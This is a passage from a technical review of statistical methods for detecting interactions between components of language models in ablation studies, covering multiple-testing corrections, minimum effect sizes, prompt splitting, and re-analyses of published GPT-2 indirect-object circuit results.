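When the metric comes from logits and the replacement activations are fixed, there is no run noise for the pairs to share. The errors then come from the choice of prompts, and the errors for two pairs are positively correlated if their interactions rise and fall together across prompts. The correlation can also be negative. If B backs up A on some prompts and C backs up A on the others, a sample with too many prompts of the first kind overestimates the strength of the interaction between A and B and underestimates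 the strength of the one between A and C.

Bonferroni and BY remain valid under all of these correlations. BH can exceed its nominal false discovery rate in two-sided tests on correlated, normally distributed estimates, the usual situation in an ablation study. Statisticians believed for about twenty years that it could not, until Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, gave a counterexample found by the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro. With BH set to 1%, the false discovery rate in the counterexample is above 1.04%. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, showed that at a nominal 5% the worst-case rate is at least 6.3%, even if all the correlations are positive. For one-sided tests, BH is safe if no correlation is negative.

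*Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (Wei, 2026) proves an upper bound on BH's false discovery rate under Gaussian dependence that doesn't depend on the number of tests. For two-sided tests at a nominal 5%, the bound is 41%. To guarantee 5% from this bound, a researcher would have to run BH at about 0.32%. BY is less strict, since it is equivalent to running BH at 0.51% for 10,296 pairs and 0.36% for 523,776. Using Wei's bound is less strict than BY only above about 3.4 million tests, such as tests of the 178 million triples among 1,024 heads.

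These are worst cases, and with weak correlations BH is close to its nominal level on average. The result of a single experiment is much less predictable. Sun (2026) simulated 10,000 tests, 90% of them without a real effect, in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*. With BH set to 10% and a typical correlation of 0.1, the false share averaged 9%, as expected, but its standard deviation between experiments was about 5 percentage points, compared with 1 point for independent tests. A researcher who runs the experiment once could easily get a list with 4% or 14% false interactions.

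Resampling the largest statistic accounts for the correlations between pairs. The researcher starts with a table of interactions that has one row per prompt and one column per pair. For each row, the researcher tosses a coin to decide whether to reverse the signs of all its entries. This removes any real average interaction but preserves the correlations, because the whole row changes together. The researcher then recomputes every pair's ratio of mean to standard error and records the largest in absolute value. After repeating this a thousand times, the researcher takes the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed as the threshold for the original data.

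Like Bonferroni, this method limits the chance of even one false positive, but its threshold is lower if many pairs carry the same information. If the 10,296 tests behaved like 500 independent ones, the threshold would be about 3.9 standard errors instead of 4.57, and the experiment would need 2.9 times as many prompts as a single test instead of 3.7. The method needs no further model runs, but it assumes that positive and negative values are equally likely when there is no interaction.

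A thousand repetitions are enough because the researcher needs only one threshold. Computing a separate p-value for each pair by resampling takes many more, since B repetitions can't give a p-value below 1/(B + 1). B would have to be over 200,000 to reach the Bonferroni level for 10,296 pairs.

For the conclusion to apply to other sentence templates, the test has to flip signs for whole templates instead of single prompts. Four templates allow only 16 combinations of signs, so no p-value can be below 2/16, or 0.125, and no pair can be significant at the 5% level. Significance at that level requires at least six templates.

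### Interactions too small to matter

All of these corrections apply to tests of whether an interaction is exactly zero, and interactions in a real network rarely are. With enough prompts, nearly every pair therefore becomes significant, however strict the correction. The next table assumes that the true interactions of the 10,296 pairs are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02 logits, and that each interaction varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2. Both tests use the Bonferroni threshold.

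| Prompts | Pairs significantly different from 0 | Pairs significantly larger than 0.05 in size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,732 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 6,686 | 34 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,921 | 112 |

The number of pairs in the middle column depends mostly on the size of the experiment. The last column uses a minimum effect of 0.05 logits, so it includes a pair only if its estimate is more than 0.05 logits plus 4.57 standard errors from zero. As the number of prompts grows, this count approaches 128, the number of pairs whose true interaction is larger than 0.05 logits.

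The minimum effect size has to come from the research question, and the researcher should choose it before seeing the results. It could be a fraction of the intact logit difference, for example. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) uses a minimum to study how jointly suppressing a group of neurons affects another neuron in small networks. The change in the target neuron has to exceed a set fraction of that neuron's normal variation, with a Bonferroni correction for each group size.

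Bleher's results also show that passing such a test doesn't make a relationship meaningful. Randomly initialised networks produced about as many significant relationships as trained ones. In one of the two architectures, five of twelve results from untrained networks contained more relationships than the trained network did on the same class of inputs. The test also checks only whether suppressing the group has an effect. It doesn't subtract the effects of the individual neurons, so a significant result isn't necessarily an interaction.

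To claim that two components don't interact, a researcher needs an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the interaction is large enough to matter. The researcher concludes that the interaction is negligible if its whole 90% confidence interval lies between minus and plus the smallest interaction that matters. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* uses equivalence tests with margins fixed in advance to show that certain changes to a model make no practical difference.

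### Knockoffs and replication in a second model

Researchers who study interactions between a model's input features face the same multiple-testing problem, and two recent methods address it. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DIAMOND, which works without p-values. DIAMOND gives every feature a knockoff, an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but carries no extra information about the outcome. A model is then trained on the originals and the knockoffs together. Any interaction it appears to find with a knockoff is false, so the number of these can be used to estimate how many of the interactions found between original features are false.

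For a given cut-off, DIAMOND estimates the false share as

(pairs with at least one knockoff − 2 · pairs with two knockoffs) / pairs of originals

where all three counts include only pairs that score above the cut-off. The subtraction is necessary because each pair of originals has three counterparts with knockoffs, one of which contains two. Suppose 40 pairs of originals score above the cut-off, along with 12 pairs that contain a knockoff, 2 of which contain two. The estimate is (12 − 4)/40, or 20%.

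Chen and colleagues tested DIAMOND on ten simulated functions, each with 20,000 samples and 30 features, of which only ten affected the outcome. DIAMOND met the target false discovery rate of 20% with every type of model they tried, but only after they removed the effects of single features from the interaction scores. Without this correction, two features that each mattered alone received a high score even if they didn't interact. The ablation formula doesn't need the correction because it already subtracts the single effects.

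Three simpler methods failed to control the false discovery rate. Two calculated p-values from permutations and applied BH or BY. BY allows for any dependence between tests, so its failure suggests that the p-values were wrong, which correcting for multiple tests can't fix. The third method estimated a false discovery rate for each feature and gave each pair the higher of its two features' rates, on the assumption that important interactions occur between important features.

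*Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) introduces LENS, a method that checks whether an interaction found in one model reappears in a second. LENS divides the data into three parts and trains one model on each of the first two. For every pair of features, it varies both features over a grid, averages the first model's predictions at each point, and subtracts each feature's individual effect. The remaining table is the interaction pattern. LENS then uses the third part to measure how strongly the second model reproduces this pattern.

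A pair passes if the reproduced strength is significantly above all three of these minimums: a quarter of the pair's strength in the first model, a quarter of the typical strength of all pairs, and 2% of the standard deviation of the predictions. LENS applies the BY correction to all pairs at the 5% level. In data on French motor insurance, the vehicle's age interacted strongly with both its brand and its region in the first model. The second model reproduced 78% of the pattern with brand but only 3% of the pattern with region, so LENS rejected the interaction between age and region.

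Gao and Sun compared the methods on simulated data with 50 features, which form 1,225 pairs. One set of simulations contained no interactions and another contained three. The table gives averages over 20 runs and includes iLOCO, which tests interactions by retraining the model without one or both features.

| Method | Runs with a false pair when none interact | False share of the list with three real interactions | Share of the three found |
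|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 10% | 1% | 100% |
| DIAMOND | 90% | 18% | 93% |
| iLOCO, with separate training and test data | 45% | 98% | 100% |

When there are no interactions, every reported pair is false, so the false discovery rate is the chance of reporting any pair. For DIAMOND this was 90%, far above its target of 20%. Chen and colleagues' tests couldn't reveal the problem because all ten of their functions contain interactions. On those functions, LENS reported no false pairs and found 62% of the real ones, while DIAMOND found 31%. Among interactions that change predictions by at least 2% of the predictions' spread, LENS found 91% and DIAMOND 45%, but 2% is also LENS's own minimum.

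The minimum effect contributed more to this accuracy than the significance level did. Raising the level from 1% to 20% didn't change any of the simulated results. When Gao and Sun removed the 2% minimum, LENS with a neural network reported an average of 403 false pairs among 50 features that didn't interact. Its two models had learned the same faint, spurious patterns, so the patterns replicated almost perfectly. But raising the minimum to 5% reduced the share of larger interactions that LENS found with tree models from 91% to 64%.

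Most of DIAMOND's false pairs in the data without interactions combined two features that each had a curved effect of its own. *Benchmarking Statistical Methods for Environmental Chemical Mixtures* reports the same problem with two regression methods. In data without interactions, the methods selected an average of 3.6 and 4.7 false pairs when the single effects were linear, and 6.6 and 6.7 when they were nonlinear. This source of error disappears when a component has only two states, intact and ablated, because two points always fit a straight line. It could return if a researcher ablates components by different amounts.

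Neither method transfers directly to the components of one fixed model. DIAMOND requires training the model with the knockoffs in place, but a finished network was trained without knockoffs of its attention heads. LENS requires matching features between two models, which is hard for attention heads, and a second model would show what training tends to produce rather than how the first model works.

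The noise is also different. LENS has to remove patterns that a model learned by accident from its training data, but in a fixed network an accidentally learned interaction is still part of how the network works. The uncertainty is whether an interaction measured on some prompts also occurs on others, so a second set of prompts replaces LENS's second model. LENS's minimum effect and its single correction over all pairs apply unchanged.

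### Screening by single effects

Many researchers avoid testing every pair by first choosing the components with the largest individual effects. If 20 of 144 heads pass this screen, only 190 pairs remain. Each prompt then needs 211 runs instead of 10,441, and the Bonferroni threshold falls from 4.57 to 3.65 standard errors, which reduces the number of prompts needed by 31%. Nearly all of the reduction in total runs comes from testing fewer pairs rather than from the lower threshold.

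But a screen removes components that matter only in combination. The table compares single effects in the intact model with main effects, which average over both states of the other component. The last row describes a circuit that fails only if exactly one of its two components is missing.

| Circuit | Single effect of A | Main effect of A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works only if A and B both work | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
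| Works if either A or B works | 0 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Fails only if exactly one is missing | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Single effects miss the second circuit completely. This is a serious problem when studying language models, because *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) lists massive redundancy between heads among the robust findings of ablation studies. Main effects from random masks would detect the second circuit but miss the third, so a researcher who can run both screens should keep any component that passes either.

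Another compromise is to pair each selected head with every other head, including those that were not selected. For 20 selected heads this makes 2,670 pairs, about a quarter of the total. This method can find a dormant backup if the head it backs up has a visible effect of its own, but it can't find two heads that hide each other's effects entirely.

Building up from smaller groups to larger ones has a similar weakness. Bleher tests a group of neurons only if all its smaller groups have already passed, which keeps the number of tests manageable. In one network built by hand to sort points into quadrants, a neuron responds only if two others are both active. The method missed this because those two neurons don't affect each other, so it never tested all three together.

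### Separate prompts for selection and testing

A researcher who picks out the most promising pairs has to test them on prompts that were not used to pick them. Suppose that none of the 10,296 pairs interact, and the researcher takes the 20 with the largest estimates. By chance, about 26 pairs will have p-values below 0.0025, the Bonferroni level for 20 tests. If the researcher tests the 20 on the same prompts and corrects only for 20 tests, all 20 will usually pass. On new prompts, the chance that any of them passes is at most 5%.

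Screening by single effects also requires separate prompts, even though it doesn't use interaction estimates, because those estimates subtract the single effects and so share their errors. If run noise makes the single effect of A appear 0.1 logits too large, A's interaction with any other component will on average appear 0.1 logits too low. Selecting the components with the largest single effects favours overestimates, so testing them on the same runs creates spurious negative interactions, which look like chains.

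Splitting the prompts can also save runs. In the earlier example, detecting an interaction of 0.1 logits among all pairs with 80% power took 733 prompts and about 7.7 million runs. The researcher could instead run every pair on 200 prompts and keep those whose estimates are more than 1.5 standard errors from zero. The real interaction has a 91% chance of passing this stage, and about 1,376 pairs that don't interact also pass. Testing the remaining pairs on 705 new prompts, with a Bonferroni correction for their number, gives the same overall power.

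| Design | Prompts | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs on every prompt | 733 | 7.7 million |
| All pairs on 200 prompts, then about 1,376 pairs on 705 new ones | 905 | 3.2 million |

The second set of prompts also gives unbiased estimates of the size of the selected interactions, while the estimates used to select them are too large on average. If the conclusion should apply to other templates, the two sets need different templates. Otherwise an interaction that occurs only with one wording will pass both stages.

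Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, split the prompts in this way to study single effects in GPT-2 small. The model had to continue a repeated sequence of words, and Huang measured the log-probability of the right word. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads on 100 prompts, chose the five with the largest effects, and measured them again on 100 others. Their average effect on the new prompts was 0.412, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five heads. None of 1,000 random sets had as large an effect as the chosen five, which gives a p-value of 0.001, the smallest that 1,000 draws allow.

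The heads ranked almost the same in both halves (rank correlation 0.974), so choosing and testing them on the same prompts would have made little difference here. The chosen heads seemed to matter more for this task than for arithmetic (p = 0.078), but the evidence was weaker when Huang repeated the experiment with 500 prompts (p = 0.274).

Comparing with random heads also avoids the problem that almost no effect is exactly zero. For interactions, a researcher could compare the selected pairs with random pairs from the same layers, measured on the same new prompts. This would test whether the selected pairs interact more than ordinary pairs do, which is useful to know even if every pair interacts a little.

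## Measured interactions in language models and their error bars

The best-documented interactions in a language model come from the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John handed a book to" and should continue with "Mary". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that are mainly responsible for the model's performance on this task and grouped them by role.

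| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | 9 | Detect which name appears twice, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer later heads away from the repeated name |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Compensate when the name movers fail, to varying degrees |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Push the output away from "Mary" |

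L9H9, the strongest name mover, is head 9 in layer 9, and other heads follow the same notation.

### The circuit and the other 118 heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated these heads on 1,000 prompts. They took the replacement activations for each prompt from a partner prompt with the same template but three different names, none repeated. The last column of the table is calculated from the published intervals.

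| Heads ablated | Drop in logit difference, with 95% interval | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 ± 0.14 | 2.3 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 ± 0.08 | 1.3 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 ± 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Interaction | −2.52 ± 0.08 | 1.3 |

Ablating every head lowers the logit difference less than ablating the circuit alone, and this holds on 860 of the 1,000 prompts. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated.

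The interaction has a narrower interval than the circuit's own effect, although it combines four cells instead of two. This is possible because every prompt went through all four cells. Treating the three effects as independent would give an interval of ±0.22, almost three times the actual width. The damage from ablating the circuit and the damage from ablating all heads must have a correlation of roughly 0.4 or more across prompts.

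The interaction is 62 standard errors from zero and the circuit's effect is 67, so the two are about equally easy to detect.

In a search over all 10,296 pairs of heads with a Bonferroni correction, an interaction has to be 5.41 standard errors from zero to be detected with 80% power. If every pair's interaction had the same standard deviation across prompts, 1.3 logits, then 1,000 prompts would be enough to detect interactions of about 0.22 logits or more. Interactions between individual heads usually vary less than the interaction between these two large groups, so the next table also uses the noise levels of single pairs.

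| Source of the noise level | Standard deviation | Smallest detectable interaction, one test | Smallest detectable interaction, all 10,296 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit and the other heads | 1.29 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Widest interval among 44 measured pairs of heads | 0.52 | 0.046 | 0.088 |
| Weakest of those pairs, at most | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

### Forty-four pairs of heads

The 44 pairs combine each of the four S-inhibition heads with the nine heads that detect the repeated name and the two negative name movers. All 36 interactions with the detecting heads are negative, as they would be in a chain. The strongest, −0.503, is between L8H6 and the induction head L5H5. Ablating L5H5 normally lowers the logit difference by 1.08, but only by 0.58 when L8H6 is already ablated.

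All eight interactions with the negative name movers are positive, from +0.11 to +0.63. Ablating the negative name mover L10H7 improves the logit difference by 1.25, but by only 0.62 after ablating L8H6. Ablating both heads therefore leaves the model worse off than the two single effects predict. This makes the interaction positive, but it doesn't mean that the heads back each other up.

All 44 intervals exclude zero, though Vaidyanathan and colleagues report them without correcting for multiple tests. If none of the 36 pairs with detecting heads interacted, about two of their intervals would exclude zero by chance, so false positives can't explain the overall pattern. The 36 results aren't independent, however, because they come from the same prompts and many share a head.

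A correction matters for individual pairs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report the 44 estimates but only the widest interval, ±0.032. As a conservative check, the table shows how many pairs would still pass if every pair had that interval.

| Bonferroni correction for | Threshold, in logits | Pairs with detecting heads that pass | Pairs with negative name movers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 pairs | 0.053 | 20 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
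| All 10,296 pairs | 0.075 | 15 of 36 | 8 of 8 |

Correcting for 44 pairs is reasonable here because Wang and colleagues had already documented the groups, so nobody chose these pairs for their large interactions in the new data. The remaining pairs may well pass too, depending on their individual intervals. The weakest interaction, −0.004 between L7H3 and L2H2, would need a standard error of about 0.0012 or less to pass.

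Even if the weakest interaction is real, it is tiny. It is 7% of the single effect of L2H2, which is only 0.059 logits, and less than a thousandth of the circuit's effect. A researcher interested only in interactions above 0.05 logits would ignore it even if it were confirmed on many more prompts.

### Single effects with wider intervals than interactions

Vaidyanathan and colleagues publish separate intervals for the backup name movers' single effects and interactions, which allows a direct comparison. All figures are in logits, with 95% intervals.

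| Backup head | Single effect | Interaction with L9H9 | Interaction with all three name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H0 | −0.024 ± 0.008 | −0.014 ± 0.003 | +0.009 ± 0.004 |
| L9H7 | +0.336 ± 0.020 | +0.040 ± 0.004 | +0.028 ± 0.006 |
| L10H1 | +0.110 ± 0.020 | +0.008 ± 0.005 | +0.017 ± 0.009 |
| L10H2 | +0.052 ± 0.024 | +0.146 ± 0.009 | +0.260 ± 0.015 |
| L10H6 | +0.177 ± 0.031 | +0.060 ± 0.007 | +0.097 ± 0.013 |
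| L10H10 | +0.113 ± 0.019 | +0.050 ± 0.009 | −0.015 ± 0.016 |
| L11H2 | −0.359 ± 0.033 | +0.008 ± 0.011 | +0.596 ± 0.044 |
| L11H9 | +0.045 ± 0.017 | +0.017 ± 0.005 | +0.066 ± 0.008 |

In the table, the interactions with L9H9 have intervals two to five times narrower than those of the backup heads' single effects. The interactions with all three name movers are also more precise than the single effects, except for L11H2. If the runs were independent, every interaction would have an interval about 1.4 times as wide as that of a single effect.

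L11H2 also shows how a pairwise search can miss a strong interaction. Its interaction with the name mover L9H9 is indistinguishable from zero, but its interaction with all three name movers together is +0.596. The difference must come from the other two name movers or from higher-order interactions. L11H2 lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but raises it by 0.24 once the three name movers are removed.

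Precise intervals can also show that an interaction is negligible. For L9H0, L10H1 and L10H10, the 90% intervals for the interaction with all three name movers lie entirely between −0.03 and +0.03 logits, so each head's interaction is negligible by an equivalence test with a margin of 0.03. One might have expected these heads to take over when the name movers fail, because they behave like name movers.

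The comparison is less one-sided when the interaction is between a head and everything that bypasses it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's effect twice, once with the rest of the model processing the original prompt and once with the partner prompt, and took the difference as the interaction. Among the 26 circuit heads, the interaction's interval is narrower than the single effect's for 11 heads, equally wide for six and wider for nine.

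L9H9 is one of the nine. Its single effect is only 0.294 ± 0.037 because other heads compensate for its loss, while its interaction with the rest of the model has a magnitude of 2.281 ± 0.066. The interaction varies almost twice as much between prompts as the single effect, which is expected when other parts of the network can replace a component. It is still far easier to detect because it is almost eight times as large.

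The choice of partner prompt also affects these interactions. If each head had the same effect in both backgrounds, the rank correlation across heads between the two sets of measurements would be 1. It is 0.509 when the partner prompt has three new names and 0.919 when it only swaps the two original names. The intervals describe variation between prompts for one kind of partner, so they don't cover the effect of this choice.

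### Groups of heads under four wordings

Erramilli's indirect-object study treated the three name movers, the eight backups and the two negative name movers as whole groups and measured the interactions between these groups. Its intervals come from a crossed bootstrap over four wordings and 128 pairs of names.

| Groups | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers and backups | about 1.08 | 1.268 (1.013 to 1.558) |
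| Name movers and negative name movers | 1.830 (1.569 to 2.076) | 1.681 (1.474 to 1.889) |
| Backups and negative name movers | about 0.50 | 0.518 (0.416 to 0.618) |
| All three groups | 0.319 (0.215 to 0.439) | 0.601 (0.417 to 0.790) |

The two approximate figures are calculated from Erramilli's averages per pair of heads. The largest interaction involves the negative name movers, which suppress a name that other heads have already begun to copy. Under mean ablation, removing the negative name movers raises the logit difference by 2.27, but by only 0.44 if the name movers have already been removed, because there is then little left to suppress.

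The three-way interaction in the last row is no noisier than the pairwise ones. Under zero ablation, its interval extends about 0.19 on either side, compared with 0.27 and 0.21 for the two larger pairwise interactions. If the runs were independent, its interval would be about 1.4 times as wide as that of a pairwise interaction.

The three-way interaction is nearly twice as large under zero ablation as under mean ablation. The two intervals overlap slightly, but both estimates come from the same prompts, so only an interval for the difference could show whether the difference is real. The three-way interaction also means that each pairwise interaction depends on whether the third group is ablated. Under zero ablation, the interaction between name movers and backups would rise from 1.27 to 1.87 if the negative name movers were also ablated.

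Single effects can depend on the ablation type even more. The name movers' single effect, calculated by subtraction, changes sign from about +0.30 under mean ablation to −0.12 under zero ablation, while their interaction with the negative name movers falls by only 8%.

Erramilli's intervals are much wider than those of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, although both studies used about 1,000 prompts. If the 1,024 prompts were independent, the interval of 1.569 to 2.076 would imply a standard deviation across prompts of about 4 logits. That is three times the figure for the circuit and the remaining heads, so most of the uncertainty probably comes from using only four wordings. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that different sentence templates activate different sets of components, which supports this explanation.

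Because a bootstrap over only four wordings understates the uncertainty, the correct intervals could be up to 1.9 times as wide. Even at that width, all the published intervals for pairwise and three-way interactions would exclude zero. The difference between the two largest interactions under zero ablation is 0.413, and its widened interval, about 0.04 to 0.79, would only just exclude zero. Under mean ablation the difference is 0.750, with a widened interval of roughly 0.40 to 1.10, so there is less doubt that it is above zero.

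### Interactions that improve predictions

A large interaction doesn't always help predict the effect of ablating another set of heads. Erramilli tested this with 239 masks that ablated subsets of the same 13 heads, on 256 pairs of names in one wording. A model without interactions predicted the effect of new masks with an average error of 0.386 logits. The table shows how much each interaction improved that prediction.

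| Interaction added | Average error | Improvement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers and backups | 0.377 | 0.0083 (0.0064 to 0.0101) |
| Name movers and negative name movers | 0.259 | 0.1265 (0.1195 to 0.1338) |
| Backups and negative name movers | 0.386 | −0.0002 (−0.0015 to 0.0011) |
| All three | 0.236 | 0.1499 (0.1425 to 0.1578) |

The interaction between backups and negative name movers is about 0.5 logits when both groups are fully removed, yet adding it to the model brings no detectable improvement. Few masks remove most of both groups, so the full interaction rarely appears. The intervals come from resampling prompts with a fixed split of the masks into training and test sets, so they don't include variation between wordings or between splits. When Erramilli varied the split 200 times, adding the interaction between name movers and negative name movers helped every time,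 while adding the one between backups and negative name movers helped 154 times.

On a larger model, Qwen-2.5-7B, Erramilli found no benefit from including interactions. The interventions pushed the model's activity along eight directions, one in each of eight layers, and the metric compared the probabilities of refusing and complying with a request. An additive model explained 98.29% of the variance in this metric on new interventions, and adding all 28 pairwise products raised this to 98.35%. The products increased the average error by 0.3%, with a 95% interval from a 3.6% increase to a 5.7% decrease.

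Erramilli decided in advance that 5% was the smallest improvement that would matter. The interval extends past 5%, so Erramilli doesn't claim that the two models are equivalent. But an equivalence test normally uses a 90% interval, whose upper end would be around 4.7% if the bootstrap estimates are roughly normal. The data are therefore close to ruling out a useful improvement for these directions and prompts.

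### A joint effect without an interval

Gong and colleagues measured the same name movers and backups under zero ablation. They used one wording and four random draws of 96 prompts, and reported the averages.

| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The joint effect of all 11 heads is nearly twice the sum of their single effects. The excess of 0.63 logits combines 2,036 interactions, from pairs up to the interaction among all 11 heads, so it doesn't show which order is responsible. Treating the name movers and the backups as two groups gives an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72.

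Gong and colleagues give no interval for these figures, but their other results allow a rough estimate. After they removed the name movers, the average logit difference had a standard deviation of 0.11 across the four draws. If the excess varied by the same amount, its 95% interval would be about ±0.17. The interval would include zero only if the standard deviation were at least about 0.4. The excess is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance in which prompts were drawn, at least for this wording.

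It is less clear how well the size of the interaction carries over to other wordings. Erramilli's estimate for the same two groups under zero ablation is 1.27, with a published interval of 1.01 to 1.56, which excludes Gong and colleagues' 0.72. But that interval is for an average over four wordings, and Gong and colleagues used only one. If all the variation in Erramilli's estimate comes from the wordings, a single new wording could give a value between about 0.1 and 2.4. The two results are compatible, but neither is precise enough to predict the interaction under a new wording.

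### Neuron pairs on 16 prompts

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, rank individual neurons in MLP layers by how much each seems to contribute to a behaviour such as refusing a harmful request. The ranking assumes that contributions add up, so they tested whether pairs of neurons interact. Their metric is the average logit of refusal words such as "Sorry" minus that of words such as "Sure".

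In one test, Liu and colleagues calculated the interactions between pairs of highly ranked neurons in different layers on 16 prompts. For each prompt, they compared the sum of the interactions with the shortfall left by the single-neuron effects. A strong correlation across prompts would have meant that the interactions explain the shortfall. They found correlations near 0.2 in both models and concluded that the interactions are noisy rather than coherent. They report no confidence intervals, so those in the table use the standard Fisher transformation.

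| Model | Pairs | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 184 | 0.20 | −0.33 to 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43 | 0.18 | −0.35 to 0.62 |

Measuring more pairs doesn't narrow these intervals, because each prompt contributes only one data point to the correlation. With 16 prompts, an observed correlation has to reach about 0.50 to be significant, and the true correlation has to be about 0.65 for 80% power. Detecting a true correlation of 0.2 with the same power would take about 194 prompts. The results are therefore consistent with either no relationship or a fairly strong one.

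More prompts would narrow the interval, but the correlation still wouldn't test whether individual pairs interact. A correlation ignores the average. If the interactions added up to 1 logit on every prompt, the total would be large but couldn't correlate with anything, because it wouldn't vary. Positive and negative interactions can also cancel when all the pairs are added up. At most, the test can show that the total doesn't track the remaining error from prompt to prompt, which is relevant to whether adding pair terms would improve the ranking.

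To find out whether the pairs interact, one would calculate each pair's average interaction and its standard error. Sixteen prompts are a small sample for this too. With a Bonferroni correction for 184 pairs, an average interaction would have to be at least 1.2 standard deviations from zero to be significant. The interaction between MLP1 and MLP2 in GPT-2 small is about one standard deviation, so it would usually not be significant.

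In another test, Liu and colleagues divided the size of each interaction by the size of the pair's joint effect for all 105 pairs among the 15 highest-ranked neurons in each of four models.

| Model | Average single effect, in logits | Relative interaction, same layer | Relative interaction, different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.559 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.186 | 0.064 | 0.259 |
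| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.069 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.028 | 1.48 | 0.74 |

In Qwen3-4B, interactions between neurons are 2% to 3% of the joint effect. That figure covers only pairs in which at least one neuron has an effect above 0.5 logits on its own, so it leaves out neurons that matter only when another fails. In Llama-3.1-8B, interactions between layers average about a quarter of the joint effect. That average uses absolute values, which count noise of either sign as interaction, so part of that quarter may be noise.

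Liu and colleagues treat the last two rows as pure noise because the single effects are so small. Rounding could produce this noise even if every run is deterministic. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, which is more than the average single effect in either model.

They also argue that two neurons in the same layer must be exactly additive, because ablating one doesn't change the other's activation. The activation is indeed unchanged, but the two neurons can still interact downstream, because later layers and the final normalisation are non-linear and receive the sum of both neurons' outputs.

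### Noise relative to the size of the effect

Single-component scores also vary between prompts. For the connections that Méloux and colleagues scored exactly, the standard deviation was often close to half the mean. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report more variation for whole heads. When they restored one head's original activation while the rest of the model processed the partner prompt, the standard deviation exceeded the mean effect for 22 of the 26 circuit heads. Their intervals imply that this is also true of the ordinary single effects for at least 15 of the heads.

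Dividing the standard deviation by the mean lets us compare single effects with interactions. The last column applies the formula for 80% power in a single test. When the number of prompts is small, a t-test would need about two more.

| Measurement | Standard deviation relative to mean | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Typical single connection, exact score | 0.5 | 2 |
| Circuit of 26 heads | 0.48 | 2 |
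| Circuit and the other 118 heads, interaction | 0.51 | 2 |
| L9H9, single effect | 2.0 | 32 |
| L9H9 and the rest of the model, interaction | 0.47 | 2 |
| L10H2, single effect | 7.4 | about 440 |
| L10H2 and the three name movers, interaction | 0.93 | 7 |
| L5H5 and L8H6, interaction | at most 1.03 | about 8 |

The single effects of heads that have backups or act as backups are the hardest to measure in the table. These effects are small on average in the intact model and vary from prompt to prompt, while the heads' interactions are large and more consistent. The table includes only strong interactions, which makes interactions look somewhat easier to measure than they generally are. A pair with an interaction of 0.02 logits and a standard deviation of 0.2 would need 785 prompts.

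Results become less stable when researchers turn scores into a list of important components. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, repeated the whole circuit search on each, and compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 80 have an index of 80/120, or 0.67. Méloux and colleagues conclude that small changes in the data can produce very different circuits.

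A cut-off for interactions has the same effect. Three of the 36 negative interactions are −0.049, −0.050 and −0.051. A list of interactions stronger than 0.05 would include only the last of these, although a new sample of prompts could easily change their order.

### How the four studies report uncertainty

The table compares the four studies that measured interactions.

| Study | Prompts | Interactions measured | Correction for multiple tests | Intervals |
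|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | 1,000 prompt pairs | 44 pairs of heads, 6 pairs of MLP layers, and several groups | None | 95%, treating prompts as independent |
| Erramilli, indirect-object task | 1,024, in four wordings | 3 pairs of groups and their three-way interaction | None | 95%, resampling names and wordings |
| Gong and colleagues | 4 draws of 96, in one wording | Joint effects of groups of up to 11 heads | None | None for the joint effects |
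| Liu and colleagues | 16 | 184 and 43 pairs of neurons | No tests of individual pairs | None for the correlations |

The missing corrections matter least for Erramilli's few interactions, which are all more than five standard errors from zero. They matter more for the weakest of the 44 pairs of heads, and a reader needs the interval for each pair to apply a correction. The published correlations for the neuron pairs don't describe any particular pair, so readers can't add a correction afterwards.

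Vaidyanathan and colleagues use ± for a 95% interval, while Gong and colleagues use it for the standard deviation between four draws of prompts. Gong and colleagues report that preventing the backups from responding causes a loss of 0.57 ± 0.09 logits, which corresponds to a 95% interval of about ±0.14 for the average. They did calculate 95% intervals from all 384 prompts when comparing methods for finding backup heads, and could have done the same for the joint effect.

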